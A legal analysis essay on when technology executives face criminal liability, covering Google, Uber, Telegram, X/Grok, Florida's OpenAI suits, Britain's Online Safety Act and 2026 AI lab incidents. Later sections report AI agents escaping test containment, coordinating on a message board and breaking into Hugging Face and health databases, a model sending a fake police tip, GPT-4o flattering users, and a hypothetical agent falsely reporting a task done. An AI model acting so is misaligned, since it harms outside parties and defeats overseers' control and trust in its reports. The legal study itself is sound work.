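Carlos Abarca was fined about five weeks' pay over a failed computer migration. Prosecutors have pursued other technology executives, usually because somebody used their company's product to commit a crime, but courts have rarely convicted anyone on that basis. The best-known conviction to survive appeal is that of Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, for hiding a security failure from the government.

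### Google's executives and the bullied boy

In 2006 pupils at a technical school in Turin filmed themselves insulting and hitting a disabled classmate, and the video appeared on Google Video, a video-sharing site. According to Istituto Bruno Leoni, an Italian think tank, it stayed online from 8 September to 7 November and reached the site's ranking of the funniest videos. Google removed it within hours of receiving a report.

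Prosecutors charged four Google executives with defamation and breaches of privacy law after a complaint by Vivi Down, a charity for people with Down's syndrome. VareseNews' *Condannati i dirigenti di Google per il video di un disabile picchiato* (2010) reports that a Milan court convicted three of them and acquitted the fourth. The three convicted were Google's chief legal officer, its global privacy counsel and a former chief financial officer. Matzneller (2014) reports in *Supreme Appeal Court Finds Google Executives Not Liable for Violent Video* that all three received suspended six-month sentences for the privacy breaches.

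The case against them drew on article 40 of Italy's Criminal Code, which treats a person who fails to prevent a crime as having committed it if they had a legal duty to prevent it. WILMap's *Corte di Cassazione [Supreme Court], Third Criminal Section, Google-Vividown, 5107/14* attributes this reasoning to the trial court. But in the passage of the judgment that VareseNews quoted, the judge held more narrowly that Google was responsible for the personal data in the videos and had hidden its privacy notice so deep in the terms of use that the notice was useless. This was an odd reason for a prison sentence, since a clearer notice would hardly have stopped the bullies.

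The Milan appeal court acquitted all three executives in December 2012. The privacy offence applied to people who processed data unlawfully in order to profit or cause harm, and the court held that this required deliberate wrongdoing. Executives who did not know the video existed could not meet that requirement, even if they knew that users sometimes upload cruel videos. Their lawyer told reporters that Google did not have a newspaper editor's duty to check content, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

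Italy's highest court agreed a year later. It classed Google Video as a host that stored other people's videos and contributed nothing to them. Under European e-commerce rules, a host did not have to monitor what users uploaded. It could become liable only if it learned of illegal content and failed to remove it.

The executives' lack of a duty to check videos mattered as much as their lack of knowledge. A British prosecutor alleging neglect might argue that somebody at Google should have investigated a video of bullying once it appeared in a public ranking. That argument fails if the law did not require anyone to look. The acquittals were right, because none of the three had the job of vetting videos. But under this rule nobody at Google was at fault, even though the video of the boy's humiliation stayed online for two months.

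### The cover-up at Uber

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017, was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a data breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the judgment that upheld his conviction, describes the events behind the case.

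In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code on a public website and downloaded information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating the company's security. Sullivan joined Uber the following year and helped it respond to the investigation. He gave FTC staff a presentation and, in November 2016, testified under oath.

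Ten days after his testimony, Uber's chief security officer learned that hackers had broken into the company again in much the same way and taken records of about 57 million users and drivers. *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, reports that he told a subordinate they "can't let this get out".

Sullivan's team traced the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely said they had taken none. Sullivan also approved statements telling the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had just shown that some of it was not. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked what had happened, Sullivan told him that the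 hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and misprision of a felony. To prove obstruction, prosecutors had to show that the FTC had a proceeding under way, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he corruptly tried to impede it. Misprision of a felony means knowing that someone has committed a serious crime and concealing it from the authorities. The felony in this case was the hackers' break-in.

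Neither offence depended on how well Uber had protected its data, so Sullivan could have been guilty of both even if its security had been excellent. If he had reported the second breach promptly, Uber would have faced a tougher settlement, but there would have been no cover-up to prosecute him for.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the duty to inform the FTC was Uber's, not his. The judges did not decide whether he had a duty of his own. Nobody disputed that Uber had one, and under federal law a person who wilfully causes someone else to break such a duty is also guilty. The judges were sure that any jury that found he had withheld information to obstruct the FTC would also have found that he caused Uber's failure to inform it. An executive therefore cannot escape liability just because the legal duty to report belongs to the company.

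Sullivan also argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the break-in retrospectively, leaving no felony to conceal. The court held that authorisation must exist at the time of access. If companies could grant it afterwards, they could presumably also withdraw it afterwards, and an honest researcher's authorised access might become a crime. Sullivan had prosecuted hacking for the government, so he could hardly deny knowing that it was a serious crime.

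Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison for Sullivan, according to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Uber Security Chief Gets No Prison Time for Hack Coverup* (2023), but the judge gave him three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The appeal court refused a rehearing in November 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

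Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, was never charged, although Sullivan had told him that the hackers had signed nondisclosure agreements. Sullivan argued that, because he had informed Kalanick, he had not caused the company's silence. The judges rejected this in a footnote, partly because Sullivan had concealed much more than the breach. The case divided security professionals, and some understandably felt exposed. A security chief has to handle the breach and deal with investigators, while the chief executive may hear only that the problem has been resolved.

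### Pavel Durov and the crimes of Telegram's users

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Investigating judges soon placed him under formal investigation, which in France requires serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. The French term is often translated as "charged", but the judges decide only later whether to send the case to trial.

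Звезда's *Основателя Telegram Дурова больше шести часов допрашивали во Франции* (2026) says Telegram founder Pavel Durov is suspected of more than ten offences. They include complicity in distributing child abuse images, in drug dealing and in fraud, and refusing to give the authorities information they had lawfully requested. The most serious, complicity in running an online platform to enable illegal transactions as part of an organised gang, carries up to ten years in prison.

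Prosecutors argue that Durov tolerated people who sold drugs and shared the images, though nobody has accused him of doing either himself. When they announced the case, they complained that Telegram had almost completely failed to answer judicial requests. They say the company knew from those requests that criminals were using its service, did nothing to stop or identify them, and so helped them by continuing to provide the service.

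Under French law, a person is complicit only if they knowingly helped with the crime. Courts usually look for a positive act, and treat inaction as complicity only when the person had both the duty and the power to intervene. In 2023, France made it easier to prosecute platforms by creating an offence for operators that allow plainly illegal sales in certain circumstances, but the operator must still allow them "knowingly".

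The case against Durov may depend on how specific his knowledge of users' crimes has to be. Anybody who runs a large messaging service knows that some of its users are criminals, and if that were enough, the head of every telephone company would be an accomplice. But a company that receives a judicial request about a particular account learns who the suspect is and what investigators think he has done. The prosecutors would need to show that Durov himself knew of such requests, or at least of the policy of ignoring them. The charge of refusing to provide information looks easier to prove, since it doesn't require treating him as a party to his users' crimes.

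Durov replied in September 2024 that it was wrong to charge a chief executive with crimes that other people commit on his platform. Later that month, Telegram changed its terms so it could give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of criminal suspects in response to valid legal requests.

The judges questioned Pavel Durov for the fourth time on 8 July 2026, for more than six hours. According to Vesti.ru's *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции* (2026), a Russian state broadcaster's report relaying the news agency AFP, his lawyers said that almost two years of investigation had produced nothing to support the accusations. No trial had been announced by early December 2026.

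### Elon Musk and the images Grok made

French prosecutors began investigating Elon Musk's social network X in early 2025 after members of parliament complained (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). At first they suspected the company of manipulating its algorithms and extracting data fraudulently. They later expanded the investigation to include Holocaust denial by Grok, a chatbot built by Musk's company xAI and available on X.

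In January 2026 two members of parliament reported that Grok had produced thousands of sexual images of real people without their consent and posted them on X. Prosecutors added the images to their inquiry. Under French law, publishing such an image carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The inquiry also covers suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images.

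Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with Europol's help, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for questioning on 20 April, but Musk did not appear.

On 7 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that the judges can summon them to do this. If they don't appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, so Musk cannot avoid this stage by staying in America. He called the original investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025.

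In late August, the judges still did not appear to have granted the prosecutor's request to place Musk under formal investigation. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was calling for this step in a forthcoming book. Publishing a book about a live case seems unwise because it gives the defence an easy way to attack her impartiality, although the judges make the decision. By early December 2026, no formal investigation of Musk had become public, and no court had convicted anyone in the case.

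The legal theory about Grok's images differs from the one about Telegram because Grok generates the images, while Telegram carries what its users send. The Italian judges acquitted Google's executives partly because Google Video contributed nothing to the videos it stored, and xAI cannot make that argument about an image its model generated. A user still has to request the image, but xAI decides which requests the model will refuse.

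That makes the companies' position weaker than Google's, but it does not show what Musk knew. In January 2026 he wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. A prosecutor would look for messages in which employees told Musk what the model was producing, or in which he approved looser limits. The dates would also matter, because it would be hard to call him an accomplice to the first few images, but easier to call him one to later images if he had read the complaints and left the feature running. X restricted the tool later in January, after public pressure in several countries.

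### Florida's criminal inquiry and its civil suit

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI. He said ChatGPT had advised the suspect on guns, ammunition, and when and where the campus would be most crowded. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged a crime.

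Florida had announced no criminal charge against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman or anyone else at the company by early December 2026.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has said that a person who gave the shooter the same answers as ChatGPT would face a murder charge. Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they intended the crime to happen. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting or knew about the conversation beforehand, so a case against Altman on this theory would fail for lack of intent.

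Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more plausible charge. It requires reckless disregard for human life, but not intent to kill. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular executive knew, or certainly should have known, that ChatGPT was likely to help people plan killings, and that he left it that way. They would also have to prove that its answers contributed to the deaths. The defence would argue that the gunman chose to kill and could have found the same facts with a search engine.

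Internal warnings would therefore matter more than the chat log. If employees had told Altman that the model was coaching would-be killers and he had refused to pay for a fix, his position would begin to resemble Peter Kite's after he received the instructors' letter. Without evidence of that kind, the log shows what the product did but little about what its chief executive tolerated.

Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, dates Florida's separate civil suit to 1 June 2026. The suit makes ten claims under consumer protection law. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reports that the state seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm caused by ChatGPT. Being a defendant in a civil suit does not make him a criminal suspect, and if he loses, he could have to pay money but could not be imprisoned.

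The civil claim is also easier to prove. Florida has to show on the balance of probabilities that OpenAI treated consumers deceptively or unfairly, for example by presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was. To make Altman pay as well, the state generally needs to show that he took part in the deception or had the power to control it, and that he knew or should have known about it. The state does not have to prove that he foresaw a shooting. Altman's public statements about safety could meet much of the test for his liability if the court finds them misleading.

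On 28 September Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order against OpenAI. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, reports that the order would stop the company from developing new models until it had added safety measures. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that the state also wants immediate limits on ChatGPT in Florida and cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' servers. The request concerns the company's future conduct, so a judge could grant it without finding that Altman had done anything wrong.

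Earlier that month, Uthmeier had proposed a new law that would impose criminal penalties on AI companies for crimes involving their chatbots (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he doubts whether existing law is enough, though he might simply want a stronger one.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's criminal liability for technology executives is narrower. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and some other services to protect users from illegal content, and children from certain harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company that breaches these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the breach alone is not a crime by the company or its managers.

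A manager can be prosecuted in two situations, the first of which involves Ofcom's requests for information. Ofcom can demand documents and answers from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the response. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the demand, lying or destroying evidence, the named manager is guilty too unless he took all reasonable steps to prevent it. He has a defence if he did not know the company had named him, or had been in the job too briefly to do anything. The more serious information offences carry up to two years in prison.

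The second situation arises when Ofcom has investigated a company, found a breach and ordered it to take particular steps. Disobeying the order without a reasonable excuse is a crime if the order concerns child sexual abuse or certain duties to protect children. An officer is also guilty if the company disobeyed with the officer's consent or connivance, or because of the officer's neglect, as under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. This offence also carries up to two years in prison.

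In December 2021 a committee of both Houses of Parliament recommended making a named senior manager criminally liable for repeated, systemic failings that put users at risk of serious harm, but the government refused. In January 2023 nearly fifty Conservative MPs backed an amendment that would have made managers criminally liable for breaching the child safety duties. To avoid a defeat, ministers instead offered a narrower offence of disobeying Ofcom's orders, modelled on an Irish law.

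The government worried mainly that frightened managers would delete lawful posts to be safe, and also that companies might invest elsewhere. The Act's requirement for "proportionate" systems created a legal difficulty too, because a manager may not know whether a system is proportionate until Ofcom or a court has decided. An order from Ofcom removes most of that doubt, so a manager who defies it cannot complain of having no fair warning, as Justice Murphy did on behalf of Joseph Dotterweich.

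These provisions are clear, but liability under them comes late. A manager could read reports for two years that his service was exposing children to abuse, do nothing, and commit no offence under them, provided he answered Ofcom truthfully and obeyed its order when it came. A late order may still protect many children from a danger that builds up slowly, such as a badly designed recommendation system, but it would be much less use against a single release that did its damage in a week.

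As passed in 2023, the Act also covers only some AI chatbots. It applies to those that let users share the chatbot's output with one another, search several websites or can generate pornography, but it may not cover a chatbot that only talks privately to one user.

Ofcom has preferred to fine companies. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its demands for information, the sort of conduct the first offence was written for. Prosecuting one of 4chan's managers would have been difficult, because the company has no office in Britain and challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court. No prosecution of a senior manager under the Act had become public by early December 2026.

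## The tests applied to AI laboratories in 2026

By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced a charge against a frontier AI executive over a safety failure. But lawyers can apply the tests from older industries to two situations AI companies now face. In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July. In the second, developers release models with faults they have described in a system card but not fixed.

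The facts about the July intrusion come mostly from OpenAI's own reports. California has added allegations that no court has yet ruled on. The outcome of each test is a matter of legal judgement, and nothing published so far establishes that any executive committed a crime.

### Who knew about the agents, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research systems. No human had told them to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators identified 1,200 agents that had used an improvised message board, 700 of which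 joined the attack. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier, as Sabin (2026) explains in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The table combines these accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
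|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | The security team responded, but its leaders did not learn of the message board, and testing resumed |
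| 8–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it told Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI, and then the whole industry |

None of these accounts describes what OpenAI's chief executive or any other officer knew before 19 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but a prosecutor who wants to charge an individual officer cannot assume that the officer knew too. Most of the people who saw the warnings were probably too junior to count as officers under the test in *R v Boal*.

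Each group also had only some of the information. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeal court allowed a jury to convict a bank by adding together what its employees separately knew. Prosecutors cannot do this with an executive and must prove what she herself knew.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, goes further than OpenAI's account. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Whether an officer ignored the signs or missed them could decide a criminal trial, because ignoring them means knowing about the danger and letting it continue, which is connivance, while missing them is at most careless.

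California's complaint names two OpenAI entities and no executives, but it allows for up to 100 more defendants. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The two sides differ about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert led it to the agents, and it then notified Hugging Face. A court judging whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate would want to know which account is right.

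### No offence by the company, no derivative liability

Under section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, and clauses like it, an officer is guilty only if the company committed an offence. A prosecutor therefore has to find a crime that OpenAI committed in July before asking what any executive knew, and Slabe argues that OpenAI may not have committed one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made a similar point to Bloomberg. He warned that when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for, existing law may hold nobody responsible.

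State law doesn't fill the gap in criminal liability. In its civil suit, California is seeking court orders, repayment of improper profits and $2,500 for each violation. The state's frontier AI law also relies on civil penalties, so a company that breaks it commits no crime for which an officer could also be liable.

The obvious law to prosecute under is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Its central offence is *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the Justice Department expects its prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned those facts about a week after the attack. Some staff had known since May that agents could reach the internet, but agents can use the internet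 without breaking into anyone's computer.

Proving that an executive was reckless would not be enough either, because the Act punishes reckless damage to a computer only if the person accessed it intentionally and without permission. An executive who ran a dangerous test without caring what the agents might attack would not have intended the break-in.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the attack, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

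The two men disagree less than it seems. Ohm's substitution of an employee for the agent shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the missing intent, because a court can attribute an employee's intentions to his employer and an agent has no such intentions. Ohm himself warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that he also described the attack as a concrete example of AI agents exposing gaps in the law.

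The Act would cover somebody who deliberately used an agent to break into a computer system. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a forbidden act as if she had done it herself, a rule that helped to convict Joe Sullivan of Uber. An executive who had ordered agents to break into Hugging Face could not defend herself by arguing that the agents lacked a guilty mind. But no published account suggests that anybody at OpenAI wanted the attack.

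### Does a repeated intrusion supply the knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, thinks the answer may change as incidents accumulate. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it did not know this could happen. He finds it unlikely that, after a second, third or fourth intrusion, a company could claim it had not acted knowingly.

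After the July attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed. According to Slabe, the company said "a misunderstanding" had left the test environments unsealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that by 24 August the British government's AI Security Institute had also announced a serious containment failure. California alleges that OpenAI and third parties have since identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that store health information.

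Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. On 9 October, a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

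Kajunju's argument is strong if an offence requires only recklessness or negligence. An executive who approved a similar test in November without better containment could hardly deny knowing the risk. The argument is weaker if the offence requires knowledge or intention. A construction company that builds a hundred tower blocks can be practically certain that some worker will be hurt, but this does not legally count as knowingly injuring that worker. Similarly, an executive may know that one test in several thousand will go wrong without knowing that any particular test will.

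A prosecutor would also have to establish when each intrusion happened, because a warning in July, for example, cannot show that executives had notice before an attack in June. Companies have not disclosed the intrusions in the order they happened. Anthropic found its three by reviewing old tests, so the news about Hugging Face cannot have put anyone on notice before they occurred. The timing of OpenAI's other incidents is also unclear, because the complaint states when people identified the attacks but not when the agents carried them out.

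### Could Britain's section 3 duty apply?

Under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, a company commits an offence by exposing people it does not employ to a risk, so a court does not have to decide what the AI agent intended or whose employee it resembles.

Testing a model would probably count as part of running the business. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords held that a chemical company's business included having its plant repaired by contractors. But the duty protects people's health and safety, and Hugging Face lost data. A prosecutor could argue that uncontrolled agents on the internet might have attacked a hospital. After the Science Museum case, the possibility of danger is enough, but the danger must be real, and these agents were looking for ways to pass a test. The alleged attacks on health databases come closer to endangering health, because changing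 a medical record could kill the patient, but merely reading one is an invasion of privacy.

The Act mainly covers work in Great Britain, so it probably would not reach an American company's tests on American servers. A laboratory that ran its tests from London could not argue that its location put it outside the Act.

Section 3 fits a public release better. Suppose a developer sells an agent to a British hospital. In the system card, the developer discloses that the agent sometimes reports a job as finished when one step has failed. The developer also gives the failure rate, says that further training reduced the fault but did not remove it, and advises customers to check important work. The chief executive read the card and approved the release. The agent then reports to staff that it has added an allergy to a patient's record when it has not, and the patient dies after receiving the wrong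 drug.

Section 3 protects outsiders like the patient. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is conducting its business whenever the agent does a job, which makes the case stronger than one against a manufacturer that sold a machine years ago. The case would be weaker if the hospital had downloaded the model and run it alone. The developer would have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which would be hard if a simple automatic check of the record would have caught the mistake.

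HSE does not appear to have brought such a case, and the courts might decide that Parliament never meant the Act to cover software of this kind. But prosecutors could plausibly charge a company under section 3 for some dangerous releases, and could then charge its chief executive under section 37.

### Staff warnings as notice

By late 2026 AI executives were receiving many warnings from their own staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources also said that some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first.

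Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Former employees can be valuable witnesses because they can testify about what they told their superiors and what their superiors replied.

A warning's value as evidence depends on what it says and who receives it. The canoeing instructors wrote to Peter Kite himself, named the missing flares and predicted a death. The employees in Mills's report spoke anonymously to a journalist and did not identify a particular model or test. Their fears also concern unreleased models, so their statements would add little to a case about the hospital's agent.

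The replies that Anthropic and OpenAI sent to Mills would matter much more if an unreleased model broke out again, because neither company could say that it had not heard the concern. A British court might well find that the report put an officer on inquiry, and that she should have asked which models were hard to control and whether anybody was still testing them. Anthropic's executives would find it difficult to say that internal testing was not their concern, because the company's reply said that its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

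Public statements about risk are weaker evidence. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but a prosecutor would have difficulty using such a general remark to prove knowledge of a specific danger. Similarly, the head of a mining company who says that mining is dangerous has not admitted knowing that a particular tunnel lacks air.

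A warning can also be specific about the model but vague about the danger. OpenAI admitted that it had released an update to GPT‑4o after some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off (FXStreet, 2025). Users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI withdrew it three days later because it flattered users too much, and said the release was "the wrong call". The testers' unease would not prove that anyone foresaw an injury, but an executive who had been through that episode would have good reason to ask more questions the next time testers were uneasy.

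The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its civil suit that OpenAI and its chief executive ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. To build a criminal case on that allegation, prosecutors would need the warnings themselves, with their dates and recipients.

### The tests side by side

Most of the tests would not be met today, because the company committed no offence or because the law covers another industry. The last two columns of the table therefore assume that a legislature had extended each test to AI and made it an offence for a company to let agents break into other people's systems or to release a model without reasonable safeguards. Only the hacking law is applied as it stands. The July column concerns an officer with overall responsibility for testing and is based only on what OpenAI and journalists have published.

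| Test | What the executive must have known | Does delegation help her? | Does a published warning help her? | July intrusion | Hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | That the access was unauthorised, and she must have intended it | Yes, unless she ordered it | No | Fails | Fails |
| Consent or connivance (Britain) | What the company was doing | Yes, if nobody told her | It proves that she knew | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
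| Neglect (Britain) | Usually, something that should have made her check | Until something puts her on inquiry | Only if she acted on it | Depends on which warnings reached her | Probably succeeds if she did not follow up the fault |
| Responsible corporate officer (US food and drug law) | Nothing | Not if she had the power to prevent it | Little | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Due diligence (New Zealand) | Nothing, but she should have found out | Only if she verified the work | Yes, as one precaution among several | Could well succeed | Depends on the other precautions |
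| Serious Accidents Punishment Act (South Korea) | That required safety measures were missing | Only if the delegate had the final say | Little | Fails, as nobody died | Depends on her safety system |
| Gross negligence manslaughter (England) | Facts that made a serious risk of death obvious | Often | Yes, if people could act on it | Fails, as nobody died | Probably fails unless she knew how hospitals used it |
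| Conspiracy to break safety rules (US mining law) | That the company was breaking rules, and she must have joined in | Yes | It may prove that she knew | Probably fails | Fails unless the release broke a rule |
| Reckless decision (British banking law, with serious harm replacing the bank's failure) | The risk, when she took the decision | Yes, if nobody described the risk | It proves awareness, but may show care | Probably fails | Could go either way |
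| Obstruction (United States) | That an official proceeding was under way, and she must have corruptly impeded it | Yes, if she hid nothing | Yes, if it was complete | No public basis for a charge | Fails |

The tests differ in how they would treat an officer who did not know about the July intrusion. If the warnings reached only the on-call staff, she did not consent to anything. A British prosecutor alleging neglect would need evidence that she had received some relevant information, such as a report of the outage on 4 July, and that following it up was part of her job.

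Under New Zealand's test, the lack of such a report to an AI executive could count against her. Tony Gibson was convicted because he had not arranged to find out whether his night-shift workers kept away from the cranes. A court could ask an AI executive who was watching the agents, whether that person could stop a test, and when that person had to call her. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked and staff traced the activity to the agents, but they let the evaluation continue. A reasonable officer would probably have required an immediate halt whenever agents left their test environment. Anthropic's unsealed environments raise a similar question, since somebody evidently believed they were sealed and nobody checked.

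Her best defence would be that nobody else had done better. Anthropic, Meta and a government institute with expertise in AI safety all had failures too. That is good evidence of common practice but, as in Gibson's case, it would not be decisive. She could also say that hundreds of agents had never cooperated in this way before, though that argument would be weaker after 21 July. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that called for "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called it "morally binding". That does not make it legally binding, but a court could use it to decide what a reasonable executive would do.

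OpenAI's actions after July would count in its executives' favour if there were another intrusion. The company delayed the release of its Astra model, isolated its test environments more strictly and spent more on monitoring. An officer would have a good defence under New Zealand's test if she could show that these measures were working, not merely that she had ordered them. The American food and drug doctrine is harsher. Under it, she would not count as powerless to prevent the intrusion, because she could have stopped the tests, and her precautions might only reduce her sentence.

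The responsible corporate officer doctrine may already apply to a few AI products. If a company sells a model to diagnose disease, the FDA can regulate it as a medical device, and an executive can be guilty of a misdemeanour if the company ships an adulterated or misbranded device. Medical device law probably would not cover an AI agent that only keeps records.

Obstruction differs from the others because it concerns what executives tell investigators, not how safe the company was. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to state investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, and that it "thwarted" the inquiry by withholding details. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, so it is poor evidence that the company hid the number from the state. California had served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the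 California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), but companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires. The complaint also accuses no individual of lying or destroying evidence, whereas Sullivan's conviction rested on false statements and a false agreement.

### Does publishing a known fault show diligence or consent?

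An officer consents under section 37 if she knows the material facts and agrees to run the business on that basis. If the hospital developer's chief executive approved the system card and then the release, a prosecutor could prove her knowledge and agreement with two documents. Saying that she had been open about the fault would not help her, because consent does not have to be secret.

But the chief executive can consent to an offence only if the company committed one, and publishing the card may help to show that it did not. A clear warning lets customers take precautions, which counts towards whether the company did what was reasonably practicable. If the warning and the company's other safeguards were enough, the company is not guilty and her knowledge of the fault does not matter. If that defence fails, the card can help to convict her.

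How much a warning helps the company should depend on whether the people in danger could use it. A hospital learns almost nothing from "The agent may make mistakes." It can act on a statement that the agent reports failed steps as complete, if the statement includes a failure rate and a recommended check. The patient will never read the warning and, like the customers in *Dotterweich*, cannot protect himself, so he depends on the hospital to act on it. If the developer knew that busy hospitals were skipping the check, the warning would no longer be much of a precaution. A system card for a public product could not have protected Hugging Face from an experimental model inside OpenAI.

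If courts treated every published fault as an admission of guilt, executives would have an incentive to publish vaguer cards or run fewer tests. Legal tests of neglect and due diligence reduce that incentive, because an officer can also be guilty of failing to look for faults. Section 387 of California's Penal Code, enacted in 1990, goes further. A manager who knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice commits a crime if she does not report it to the workplace safety regulator and warn affected employees, usually within 15 days. The law covers only dangers that a government agency regulates, so it is unclear how many AI faults would qualify. If a fault did qualify, publishing it would help show that the manager had not concealed it, but she would still have to notify the regulator and warn the employees.

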